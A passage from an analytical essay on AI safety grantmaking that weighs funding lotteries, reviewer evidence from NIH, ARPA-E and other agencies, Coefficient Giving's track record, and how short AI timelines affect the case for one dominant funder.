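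On large maps, the lottery also did much better than "best visible". The choice of rule began to matter on maps of around 100 by 100 squares, or 10,000 possible projects. Avin thinks a broad topic, such as the search for new cancer therapies, probably has more possible projects than that.

Small maps gave a different result. In *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the paper, the funder could see only projects next to those already tried. On a map of 50 by 50 squares, the lottery did slightly worse than the two rules that relied on past work. "Best visible" also did slightly worse than keeping the original researchers, possibly because it sent too many people to the same promising area. On a map of 500 by 500, the lottery did far better than both rules.

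The larger map in that comparison also had fewer researchers for its size, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of map size. The later version kept the density at one researcher for every 200 projects, and the lottery still performed best on large maps.

Avin then varied how far the funder could see, on a map of 150 by 150 squares. When the funder could see two or three steps from known work, the lottery beat "best visible". Triage kept an advantage even at four or five steps. The next table, calculated from Avin's settings, shows how much of the map these distances cover.

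| Distance the funder can see | Projects visible around each researcher | Largest share of the map visible at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 21 | 10.5% |
| 3 steps | 37 | 18.5% |
| 4 steps | 69 | 34.5% |
| 5 steps | 97 | 48.5% |

The visible area grows as researchers try new projects, but it grows slowly under "best visible" because that strategy funds only projects already inside the area. Even a funder that could judge nearly half the map at the start would do better to give some of its money to projects it couldn't judge.

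Avin averaged only five runs for each rule in these comparisons. That is enough to show a large gap between two rules, but small differences could easily be due to chance.

The lottery also has drawbacks that a funder would notice. The value of individual grants varies more than under "best visible", although the difference was small when all three changes were included. The lottery also renews fewer grants, as do triage and perfect knowledge. In this model, a funder with perfect knowledge would often replace its old grantees with newcomers, so a high renewal rate is not necessarily a sign that a funder chose well the first time. The model leaves out the experience that real researchers gain, so this is a weak argument against renewals such as Coefficient's.

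### How far can an expert grantmaker see?

In Avin's terms, the case for expert grantmakers is that they can see further than other people. A field should let them choose if they can judge projects far from anything researchers have tried. Otherwise, it should leave some choices to chance or to people with different views.

Avin thought two steps was realistic, based on a study of how academic reviewers scored research proposals. Scores were highest when about half of a proposal's key terms were new to the existing literature, and fell sharply when more than 70% were new. Avin assumed neighbouring projects were 50–70% similar and estimated that projects three steps apart would be only 6–25% similar, so reviewers would reject almost anything three steps from known work. But if similarity falls by the same proportion at each step, the range should be about 13–34%, and reviewers might accept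 some of those projects.

The study also measured what reviewers liked, not how well they predicted results. A reviewer may understand an unusual proposal and still score it low because it seems risky. Hits-based funders try to avoid this. They can also question applicants at length and may know about unpublished failed projects. These advantages should let a good grantmaker predict results better than an academic panel.

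However, new directions are harder to judge in a preparadigmatic field. In the model, people learn about an area by finishing projects there, and everyone then agrees on what the results were worth. A young field has few finished projects and no such agreement. A grantmaker could follow every project in the field and still have little idea which new direction would be valuable.

An expert's skill at judging teams probably carries over better to unfamiliar ideas. In Avin's model, the funder gains nothing from this skill, because all researchers are equally able and every project gets finished.

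So the distance is probably short for speculative alignment theory and longer for experiments on existing models. Nobody has measured it for either.

### One funder, and no harmful projects

The model has a single funder throughout, so it compares ways of choosing grants, not numbers of funders. A dominant funder could adopt triage immediately. Several funders might together understand more of the map than one does. Five who each understood a different tenth would cover half of it, but if they all understood the same tenth, they would be no better informed than one.

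*Collective allocation of science funding* (2013) simulates a much more dispersed system, in which every scientist receives a fixed amount of money and has to pass on part of their funding to other scientists. The simulation compares the resulting distribution of money with real American grants. It doesn't test which system produces more discoveries, so it can't fill the gap in Avin's model.

Avin's funder can also only choose among proposals. It can't recruit a founder for a missing project, as an active grantmaker would, or consider what its current grantees are working on. A real funder could notice that six groups were pursuing the same idea and turn down a seventh. Some of the crowding under "best visible" may therefore come from these restrictions rather than from the funder's limited visibility.

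The model also leaves out harmful projects. In the four-grant example, suppose nine in ten unfamiliar proposals are worth 6 and the tenth does 20 units of harm. Their average value is then 3.4, which is below the 4 needed for triage to beat "best visible". If none of the proposals were harmful, triage would be the better rule.

Many supporters of lotteries would screen proposals first. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, suggest that expert reviewers identify the best proposals and then choose among them at random. This reduces the risk of funding bad work but could bring back the original problem if reviewers screen out everything unfamiliar.

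A funder can screen for competence instead. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* models laboratories that differ in how careful they are, where new laboratories copy the methods of those that publish the most. In the simulations, a lottery that excluded laboratories with too many false positives was quite effective at keeping false discoveries rare. In AI safety, a funder could check whether a team was competent and whether its project was dangerous, then leave the choice of research direction to chance. Both checks need expert judgment, but neither requires the reviewer to predict which theory is right.

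### A lottery or a small grant for everyone

Sakamoto argues that Avin's assumptions about newcomers make the lottery look better than it should. In Avin's model, newcomers with projects from random parts of the map immediately replace researchers who miss a grant. Most real newcomers train in existing laboratories and start with work similar to what those laboratories already do.

Sakamoto's model has twenty researchers, who leave only after two periods in a row without doing research. The funder gives part of its money to the five with the best recent results. It either divides the rest among five lottery winners or shares it equally among all twenty. The equal shares represent baseline funding, such as the block grants that governments give to research institutions.

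When all the newcomers came from other fields, as in Avin's model, the lottery and equal shares did about equally well. The best plan awarded roughly 60–80% of the money by competition. When all the newcomers came from inside the field, equal shares did much better than the lottery, except in the very short run. Equal shares were clearly ahead when fewer than about 20% of newcomers came from outside, and the lottery was slightly ahead above 20%. These results are averages of 1,000 runs.

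The main reason is how long people in unpromising areas can keep working. Suppose a researcher never wins competitive money, and let *a* be the chance that they do no research in a given period. The expected time before they have two such periods in a row, and leave, is

(1 + *a*)/*a*²

With Sakamoto's usual settings and 20% of the money awarded by competition, *a* is about 0.75 under the lottery, because only five of the twenty researchers win each time. Researchers then last about three periods on average. With equal shares, *a* is about 0.14 and they last about 62 periods, so they have much more time to cross an unpromising area and reach something valuable on the far side.

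Sakamoto assumes that half as much money always buys half as much research, but the paper acknowledges that a very small grant may buy none at all. Someone who needs a salary and expensive computing can't do much with a twentieth of either.

For AI safety, the share of newcomers with new ideas matters more than the share with degrees in other subjects. A physicist who joins through a training programme may start on a project much like a mentor's. If most newcomers start this way, the field is less open than it looks, and a lottery among them would add little variety. A funder could instead give longer grants to researchers who already work on unusual ideas, or look for people outside the usual programmes.

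*Science Utopia?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with language-model agents playing the researchers. The disadvantages of exploring far from existing expertise built up over time, and the paper recommends that policies to encourage exploration also help exploratory researchers stay active. The agents may only be repeating what people have written about academic careers, so the simulation adds little independent evidence.

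Harnagel (2018), in *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, tried to make an epistemic landscape more realistic with data on publications and studies of peer review. When the value of projects changed over time, lotteries with and without an initial screen performed about as well as perfect selection. Harnagel thinks this result justifies pilot studies. It agrees with Avin's result on large maps.

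### Keeping some variety in practice

A funder can take a middle course between funding only its favourites and drawing every grant at random. Wu and O'Connor advise reserving some money for less promising theories. They base this on a rule for individual decisions: usually pick the option that looks best, but occasionally try another, perhaps less often as you learn more. They add that researchers who work on the less promising theories may deserve extra compensation, since they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it.

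They also suggest weighted lotteries, in which favoured approaches have a better chance but others can still win. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants and an unpopular approach has a 5% chance in each draw. That approach will get at least one grant about 64% of the time. If the funder ranked the approaches and funded the top ones, the unpopular approach might never get a grant. Reserving one grant would guarantee it support, but the funder would first have to know that the approach existed.

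Wu and O'Connor think lotteries are most useful when a field has time to explore and experts disagree about what is promising. AI safety clearly meets the second condition. They also warn that testing a variety of approaches isn't worthwhile if the tests themselves do serious harm, which is another reason to screen for dangerous projects.

Sometimes a field should keep exploring an approach even after it looks worse than the alternatives. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that works poorly alone but is very effective in combination with another treatment. A funder that dropped the drug after the first disappointing trials would never discover the combination. This is another reason for long grants, though nobody can know in advance which disappointing approaches will prove useful.

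Like Rosenstock and colleagues, they generally don't want researchers to communicate less, but make an exception for temporary separation. For example, four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately on images of a black hole, then compared their results. A large funder could likewise ask several grantmakers to judge a proposal separately before discussing it. That would make one person's mistake less likely to spread, though it would use more staff time.

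Some public funders already use lotteries, mostly in a more cautious way than triage. According to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021), the Swiss agency introduced a lottery for junior fellowship proposals close to the cut-off. This is a fair way to choose between applicants with nearly equal scores, but it does little for the unusual proposals that triage is supposed to rescue, because reviewers have already marked them down.

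A German funder draws lots among applications before experts read any of them. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this cost 68% less than ordinary peer review. The number of funded projects led by women also rose by 23%. A funder short of grantmakers could keep an open call running by having staff read a random sample of the applications. Coefficient might have done this instead of closing its call for AI governance proposals. Applicants may not save any time, though. Sakamoto cites a survey in which they spent as long preparing proposals after a lottery began as before.

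Future simulations could study a real funder instead of an imaginary one. *Silicon Reviewers*, by Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, proposes training AI agents on past evaluations, checking that they reproduce a panel's real decisions, then using them to test other funding rules. This could show which projects a panel would have chosen under triage or a majority vote. To find out whether those choices were better, researchers would still need to know what happened to the projects the real panel rejected.

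## Do expert grantmakers choose well? The evidence

Most research on how well funders choose comes from medicine, energy and defence, where public agencies keep records of applications and reviewers' scores. For AI safety, the evidence is largely funders' own accounts of their successes. Anyone judging AI safety grantmakers therefore has to rely partly on evidence about agencies that work quite differently, in fields whose experts agree much more about what counts as good work.

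### What reviewers' scores predict

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, panels of scientists score each application, and the NIH turns the scores into percentile ranks, with 0 as the best. Two economists took 137,215 grants made between 1980 and 2008 and compared their ranks with the number of papers that acknowledged each grant and the citations those papers received. A rank ten points worse was associated with about 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions. So the panels had apparently noticed something in the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

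The panels were especially good at recognising the strongest work. Grants ranked ten points worse produced 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year, which suggests that committees can spot exceptional ideas. But the sample included only grants that received funding, so it can't show how many exceptional proposals the panels turned down.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a rank of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, rank explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible rank, 17% received no citations. If the NIH could afford only half of the group and chose by rank, a grant that would end up in the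 more-cited half would have a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% if the NIH chose at random.

Both results can be true. On Fang and colleagues' figures, ten points of rank were worth about 96 citations on average, but the citation counts of grants with the same rank had a standard deviation of roughly 600. A funder choosing between two proposals would hardly notice a difference of 96. A funder making a thousand grants would gain 96,000 citations. (The real advantage may be smaller, since newer grants tended to have better ranks, and newer papers tend to collect more citations anyway.)

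This lends some support to concentration, because a small edge in judgment matters most when the person who has it makes the most decisions. But as with hits-based giving, it is hard to find out who has the edge. AI safety has no agreed way to score results, and citations would be a poor substitute. A good policy group may receive none, while a paper that helps companies build more powerful models may receive thousands.

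About 1% of the funded NIH grants had ranks worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out, but NIH staff used their discretion to fund them. These grants did better than their ranks suggested, which is some evidence in favor of discretion. But the staff presumably overruled a panel only when they had a strong reason, so we can't conclude that they would do as well if they overruled panels all the time.

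### Programme directors who overrule reviewers

At ARPA-E, the American government's agency for high-risk energy research, staff routinely overrule reviewers. The agency hires technical experts as programme directors, usually for three years. Each director designs a programme around a technical goal, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, then invites proposals, picks the winners and oversees their work. Outside experts score every proposal, but the director doesn't have to follow the scores, and the agency's head nearly always accepts the director's choices.

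*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores in each programme.

The directors took reviewers' scores into account, and an extra point on the five-point scale made a proposal about 19 percentage points more likely to win. Between proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about, although this result weakened when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with only one or two reviews. A high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, while a low score from another did it little harm. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative" over others with the same average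 score. These preferences resemble the venture capital rule that lets a single enthusiastic partner approve a deal.

The next table compares projects that would have lost on their average scores with projects that would have won anyway. The last column is a rough 95% range, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Early result | Share of all finished projects | Estimated difference for low-scoring projects | Rough range |
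|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Market activity, such as private investment or a product | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that discretion brought in more uncertain and creative projects without a significant loss of short-term performance. Their estimates are also consistent with a fairly large loss. When they ranked proposals by lowest score instead of average score, the projects that directors had funded despite their low rank were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

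Even exactly equal results would have two explanations. If reviewers' scores usually predict success, the directors must have seen something the reviewers missed. If the scores predict almost nothing, as Fang and colleagues found for the better NIH proposals, the directors could have chosen low-scoring proposals at random and done just as well. To tell skill from luck, we would need results for the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected, which the study doesn't have.

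The study has smaller problems too. Its oldest projects had started only six years before it ended, while ARPA-E hopes for a few enormous successes over decades. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it discloses that Kearney works as an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

ARPA-E is still the closest of these agencies to what supporters of expert grantmaking have in mind, since its directors shape whole programmes as well as choosing grants. But Muehlhauser's case for Coefficient's judgment relies heavily on what its staff have learned about grantees since 2015, whereas ARPA-E's directors arrive from outside and soon leave. Any benefit from their discretion therefore doesn't come from a decade of watching the same people. They also have little reason to protect a record by choosing safely.

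Staff who have discretion over grants don't always use it. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff make exploratory grants without the normal peer review. According to the Good Science Project, they could commit 5% of the agency's funds this way but used only about 0.6% of its operating budget, even though evaluators judged the grants highly successful.

### Patience and open calls

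A funder can choose good people and still get little from them if it discourages them from taking risks. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute gave its investigators freedom to experiment, tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success. NIH grantees faced shorter review cycles, had to promise particular results, and could fail to win renewal if a project disappointed. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and changed the direction of their research more.

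The scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for past achievements, but the institute picked its investigators and may have spotted people who were about to do well. If so, the result is partly evidence of good selection, which also supports expert judgment, but it is weaker evidence for the value of patience.

The result gives less support to the case for a dominant funder, because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is much smaller than the NIH and works alongside it. Biomedical scientists had access to long-term funding because a second funder offered different terms from the largest one.

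The most relevant evidence on active grantmaking comes from the US Air Force's research awards to small firms, which Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2025). The Air Force specified the technology it wanted in its conventional competitions, while firms proposed their own ideas in the open competitions it ran at the same time. The study compared firms just above and just below the cut-off for winning, since a firm that barely wins should be much like one that barely loses.

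Winning an open award led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the firm's technology. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, but it raised the firm's chances of winning another award later. Open competitions attracted new kinds of firms, which could have explained the difference. Howell and colleagues therefore ran checks, including one on firms that had applied to both kinds of competition, and still found that openness mattered.

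This result should probably worry a funder that writes a detailed list of missing AI safety projects, because it suggests that people outside the funder often know better what is worth building. But the Air Force could rely on firms that already had ideas and only needed an invitation, and active grantmakers often can't. Coefficient's project outlines are also looser than a military specification. The result is therefore a better argument for keeping open calls alongside active grantmaking than for giving up active grantmaking.

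### Shared authors and shared errors

The worry about correlated errors is also partly testable, at least among researchers. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compares published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene with the results of a separate programme of experiments, in which robots had tested many of the same drugs and genes. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction.

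The main analysis covered 2,493 claims, each supported by more than one paper. Danchev and colleagues called a community centralised when a few scientists had written many of the papers about a claim. Claims from the most centralised communities had 64% lower odds of replicating than claims from the least centralised. If 80% of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, about 59% of claims from the most centralised would.

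Part of the reason may be that researchers rarely contradict themselves. Two papers about the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they didn't. A claim with wide support that came entirely from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

This is a correlation in one area of biomedicine, and the robots' experiments also contain errors. Danchev and colleagues also point out that people who work together repeatedly tend to produce more. But the analysis was large, and its finding fits the simulations of researchers who share results too quickly.

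The study is hard to apply to funders because it measured who wrote the papers and had no data on who paid for them. One funder could pay ten independent teams to test the same claim, and several funders could support the same laboratory. Concentrated funding would cause the same problem if it produced a community in which everyone had the same mentors and methods. AI safety may be at some risk of this because of its shared training programmes. A large funder that took the risk seriously could pay outsiders to repeat important experiments, which individual donors may find too dull to support.

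None of these studies compares a field that has one expert funder with a similar field that has several. The results from ARPA-E and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute make it more plausible that discretion and patience help, but several funders could offer both. The case for one funder holding most of a field's money therefore needs support beyond this evidence.

### The AI safety record

Coefficient Giving's preferred evidence is a list of its successes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits in its annual letter that he struggled for years to describe its track record concisely. When staff wrote a short summary for its 2025 name change, they included its early start in AI safety, years before most philanthropists took the subject seriously.

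Berger's most detailed example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which Coefficient first funded with $250,000 in 2019. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger says they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. He discloses that his wife has worked for MATS since December 2025.

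That is an impressive result for a programme that began so small. But the 80% probably overstates its effect, because MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people that strong might well have found safety jobs without it. If 60 of every 100 alumni would have done so, MATS has added only 20 of those 100 to the field.

MATS could estimate the real figure as Howell and colleagues did. At those admission rates, a cohort of 100 implies between 1,400 and 2,500 applicants, many of whom must have narrowly missed out. If 70% of those near misses now work in AI safety too, the programme's effect is closer to ten percentage points than to eighty. The comparison would be imperfect because some of them will have got in on a second attempt or joined a similar programme, but it would be far more informative than the share of alumni with jobs.

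Even a perfect estimate would cover only MATS, and to judge the grantmakers we would also need to know what else they backed at the time. One success like MATS among ten speculative grants would suggest remarkable judgment or luck, while one among two hundred would be weak evidence that anyone had foreseen it, though it might still be a good return on the money. We can't tell from a list of successes which of these is closer to the truth, because nobody has followed all the failures and rejected applicants in the same way.

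Berger writes that many of the grantees that turned out to matter most didn't look promising at first, which makes foresight seem less important. If so, Coefficient's skill may have been in making many small grants and then expanding the ones that went well. That is a good strategy, and it suits a field where reviewers can't predict much. It depends more on patience and follow-up money than on an unusual ability to spot talent. A second funder could provide the later rounds, as happens in venture capital.

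Renewals also help create the successes that a dominant funder later reports. MATS could grow partly because Coefficient kept paying for it. Another group may have started just as well in 2019, failed to win a second grant and closed. It would not appear on any list of successes, and no other funder was large enough to keep it going so that people could see what it might have become. The Air Force study is a reason for caution, because firms with conventional awards kept winning more of them while producing little new technology.

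It can also be hard to tell who deserves credit for a success. Coefficient's summary includes its support for late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, but Berger adds in a footnote that Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and now works at Coefficient, deserves much more credit than Coefficient's later funding. Credit is also hard to assign in AI safety, where most groups have several donors, a founder who would probably have done something useful anyway, and staff trained elsewhere.

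Some of the record is also private. One former Coefficient grantmaker has written that many of the most impressive successes he knows about are too sensitive to describe, and he suggests that people considering the job ask grantmakers for more examples. There is no reason to doubt him, especially about policy work, where publicity can ruin a project. But outsiders can't evaluate these successes, and some failures are presumably private too.

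A funder can offer better evidence than a list without revealing confidential information. If Coefficient published its grant investigators' forecasts in bulk, along with the results and the number of grants it couldn't score, readers could check whether grants given a 30% chance of success succeeded about 30% of the time. They would still have to trust Coefficient's judgment of what counted as a success.

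The most disputed grant in the field shows how much that view matters. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, 120 times as much as it later gave to start MATS. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined its board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

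Critics think the grant gave OpenAI money and respectability, and that the laboratory went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders can answer that OpenAI later raised billions elsewhere and would probably have grown without Open Philanthropy, and that a board seat gave people worried about safety some influence over it. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. Critics might say his return shows that this influence failed when it was needed, though defenders might reply that the board at least had the power to try.

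Nearly a decade later, informed people still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant did good or harm, and the answer could determine whether the whole record is positive. Suppose MATS and nine other successes each did 1 unit of good. If the OpenAI grant brought a catastrophe even slightly closer, it could easily have done more than 10 units of harm, making the total negative despite ten successes out of eleven. If it made OpenAI somewhat more careful, it could have done more good than the other ten combined.

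## Do short AI timelines strengthen the case?

AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will have transformative effects, matter to the argument about funders because coordination and learning both take time. People still disagree about the OpenAI grant after nearly a decade, and many people in AI safety think they have much less time than that. If transformative AI is twenty years away, donors can spend a year agreeing on a plan and then wait to see how the first grants turn out. If it is three years away, that year is a third of the time left. Short timelines therefore make a funder that can decide immediately more valuable, so a field might accept more concentration than it would otherwise want.

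People disagree widely about how soon AI will transform the world or cause catastrophic harm. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in Coefficient Giving's hiring post that many employees of the leading AI companies increasingly expect full automation of AI research within a year or two. Four months later, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, but said this was uncertain. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which closed that January, gave the next 15 years as an example of when AI could cause catastrophic harm. These are forecasts of different events, but a funder would plan very differently for two years than for fifteen. Employees of AI companies see the newest systems first, though people who expect fast progress are also more likely to take those jobs.

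### What Coefficient changed

Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking in 2026, partly because it expects new donors and partly because of shorter timelines. The head of its AI work had come to expect transformative AI sooner after seeing rapid progress in model capabilities, the rise of coding agents, and AI companies' revenue growth.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the slower routine. A typical investigation took one to three months, and a complex one took four to six. The investigator's manager and senior leadership then took another week or two to approve the grant, and American nonprofits waited a median of 22 days for payment in 2024, so a typical grant took roughly two to four months in all. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations and cut some steps, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. A typical grant now needs approval from only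 one person besides the investigator.

The most striking result is the $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Coefficient Giving approved it twelve days after the first conversation, though payment comes after approval. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his mathematical ability needed little checking. It is much harder to judge in twelve days whether he can run an institute or whether top mathematicians will help with AI safety. Coefficient called this an initial grant, so it may learn more about both before committing more money.

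Fast approvals were not entirely new. According to an older Open Philanthropy page, an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small, the project was urgent or staff knew the organisation well. Larger or more complicated projects could take six to nine months or more. But approving a grant as large as Tsimerman's that quickly seems new.

Short timelines can justify investigating grants more quickly, even if some choices are worse as a result. Suppose a project works from the time it receives money until transformative AI arrives, and its value is proportional to how long it works. If AI is two years away, cutting the wait for money from four months to one gives the project 23 months of work instead of 20, an increase of 15%. The faster process is then better as long as hurried choices make the average grant less than about 13% worse. If AI is ten years away, the same three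 months add only 2.6%, and a loss of quality of about 2.5% would cancel the benefit.

### Does speed come from size or from delegation?

Several much smaller funders also decide quickly. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, offers grants of up to $20,000 and decides in about five days, according to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*. It has made 1,359 of these grants, averaging a little over $3,000. Its larger seed grants take about four weeks, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. At Manifund, a regrant can reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends it (Manifund, 2025).

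The table compares these routes with some slower ones. Most of the figures are the funders' own targets or estimates, and not all are measured from the same starting point.

| Route | Usual size of grant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days |
| Manifund regrants | $5,000 to $50,000 | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed |
| BlueDot seed grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
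| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to early 2023 | About $35,000 on average | Median of 29 days |
| SFF speculation grants | Varies | A few weeks to a month for most applicants |
| Coefficient's 2025 technical safety call | $50,000 to $5 million | First reply in 2 weeks, then about 2 months from the full proposal |
| SFF main round | Varies | 6 to 8 months from announcement to recommendations |

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute opened a research fund with a timetable of about eight to ten weeks, so a public agency can be about as quick as Coefficient's ordinary process used to be.

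Giving one person the authority to decide saves months, even with the same donor. Jaan Tallinn's money supports both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grant routes. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, a single person can in principle approve a speculation grant within a week of the request. For the 2026 main round, applications were due by 22 April, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September.

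Manifund's regranting programme offers another comparison. Aidan O'Gara was already making grants at Longview, which rarely considers anything under $200,000, when Manifund gave him his own budget. He could use it to make small grants quickly, including some that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. He had the same knowledge in both roles but more freedom with the Manifund budget.

The Long-Term Future Fund shows that a small funder can also be slow. Its departing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, up from 211 in 2020. The fund managers generally worked only three to ten hours a week, and the chair, who called herself a bottleneck, had to assign applications, chase deadlines and often provide a second opinion. She considered turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors.

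Delegated authority and enough staff time explain most of the speed of small grants. A funder's size matters when a project needs $10 million at once, since a regrantor with $100,000 can't promise that much. But the funder only needs enough money to make the grant, whatever its share of the field's funding.

SFF combines this speed with a later check by letting the next round's evaluators influence how much each person can grant in future. If Alice spends $50,000 of a $200,000 budget on a grant the evaluators admire, SFF might add $99,000 to the remaining $150,000, giving her $249,000 for next time. But main rounds are annual, so with three years left Alice would get only about three reviews, and none of them could undo a harmful grant.

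### Is there time to try something new?

Suppose a research team has a known approach that yields 0.5 units of progress per period. An untried approach has a 10% chance of yielding 0.9 units per period, and otherwise yields 0.2. The team needs to work on the untried approach for one period to find out which.

During that first period, the untried approach yields 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27 on average. Trying it therefore costs 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23. If it turns out well, the team gains an extra 0.4 in every later period, and if it turns out badly, the team goes back to the known approach. With *N* periods left, trying it first is worthwhile when

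0.1 × 0.4 × (*N* − 1) > 0.23

This requires *N* to be more than 6.75, so the team needs at least seven periods, or three and a half years if a period is six months. With less time, the team should stay with what it knows.

The argument for backing proven approaches when timelines are short, and for a funder who knows which those are, is weaker for a field with many teams than for a single team. If ten teams are using the known approach, one can test a new one while the other nine carry on. A success helps all ten, so the expected gain is ten times as large as it would be for one team alone, while the test takes no more work. Several teams can also test different approaches at once instead of one after another.

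The next table shows the average gain from testing in the first period, compared with never testing. In the last column, six teams each test a different approach with the same odds, and all ten teams switch if at least one of the six turns out well.

| Periods left | One team, testing one approach | Ten teams, one testing | Ten teams, six testing different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.19 | +0.17 | +0.49 |
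| 4 | −0.11 | +0.97 | +4.24 |
| 7 | +0.01 | +2.17 | +9.87 |
| 20 | +0.53 | +7.37 | +34.23 |

Even with two periods left, a test is worthwhile for the field, and the best number of testing teams is six. Short timelines are therefore a reason to test approaches at the same time, but not necessarily to test fewer of them.

A funder responsible for all ten teams would see this benefit directly. A donor who supports one team and counts only that team's progress would refuse to test anything with fewer than seven periods left, even though the field would gain. Charitable donors ought to count the benefit to everyone, but each might still hope that another donor's team will run the test. However, donors with different hunches might test six approaches without coordinating, while a single funder would first have to know that all six existed.

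Parallel tests have an advantage only if people can recognise success after one period and easily switch to the approach that worked. Experiments on existing models may sometimes meet those conditions. In speculative alignment theory, a team might need years to show what its approach can do, and the other nine teams might not believe the result. If a test takes two periods and only two are left, there is no time to use the result.

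### Mistakes with no time to correct them

Short timelines also make a dominant funder's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the funder of all ten teams gives an untried approach a 2% chance of turning out well when the true chance is 10%. The funder would still have one team test the approach if five or more periods remained, because even a 2% chance of helping every team for that long is worth diverting one team's work, but it wouldn't if four or fewer remained. With less time left, the funder has to rely more on what it already believes and is less likely to run the test that would correct that belief.

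Short timelines also leave fewer chances to review grants. A funder that makes two-year grants can review the results four times before a ten-year deadline but only once before a three-year one. Coefficient usually asks grantees for an update about every six months, so it can notice a problem before renewal. But these updates are much more useful for spotting a team that has fallen behind than for discovering that the whole strategy was wrong.

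Early diversity protects against this. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two methods, three people paid by other funders raised the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.95 by working on the method that the dominant funder had overlooked. Nobody had to persuade the dominant funder, which is a great advantage when there is no time to do so. This protection is weaker if outsiders' work helps only once the dominant funder acts on it.

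Fast decisions can also remove useful checks. Suppose each approver independently spots half of the bad grants that the investigator missed. One approver would let half of them through, and two would let through a quarter. Relying on one approver may be acceptable if a bad grant only wastes money. It is much harder to justify for a project that could spread dangerous information or speed up AI development, especially since faster funding would bring the harm sooner. A funder could keep the quick route for ordinary grants and require a second approver for anything hazardous.

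The changes also didn't speed up the process for everyone. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, now closed, aimed to answer first enquiries within three weeks, and most applicants could expect a reply within one. People the funder doesn't know have therefore lost a fairly quick way to pitch policy ideas.

Time is also a problem for opponents of concentration, because new funders take a while to build. When EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, it launched a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team and a seed grant of about $1 million. The new fund aims to respond quickly, since people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job instead. But it hasn't promised a response time, and it expects to be slower in its first few months. A new foundation of Coefficient's size would probably take far longer to become competent, so if AI is two years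 away, much of the benefit of building one would come too late.

Donors can spread grant decisions among more people faster than they can build new institutions. They could give budgets to experts who already know the field, as Manifund and SFF do, and those experts could start making grants within weeks. They could also give more to existing funders that sometimes disagree with Coefficient. Manifund reports that Leo Gao took an even simpler route. He asked for help with the logistics of small grants, launched his programme the same day, and soon made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for having several decision-makers less than they weaken the case for building a second Coefficient from scratch.

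### Betting on a date

Unlike the people in the examples so far, funders don't know how much time is left, and a wrong guess can distort every grant they make.

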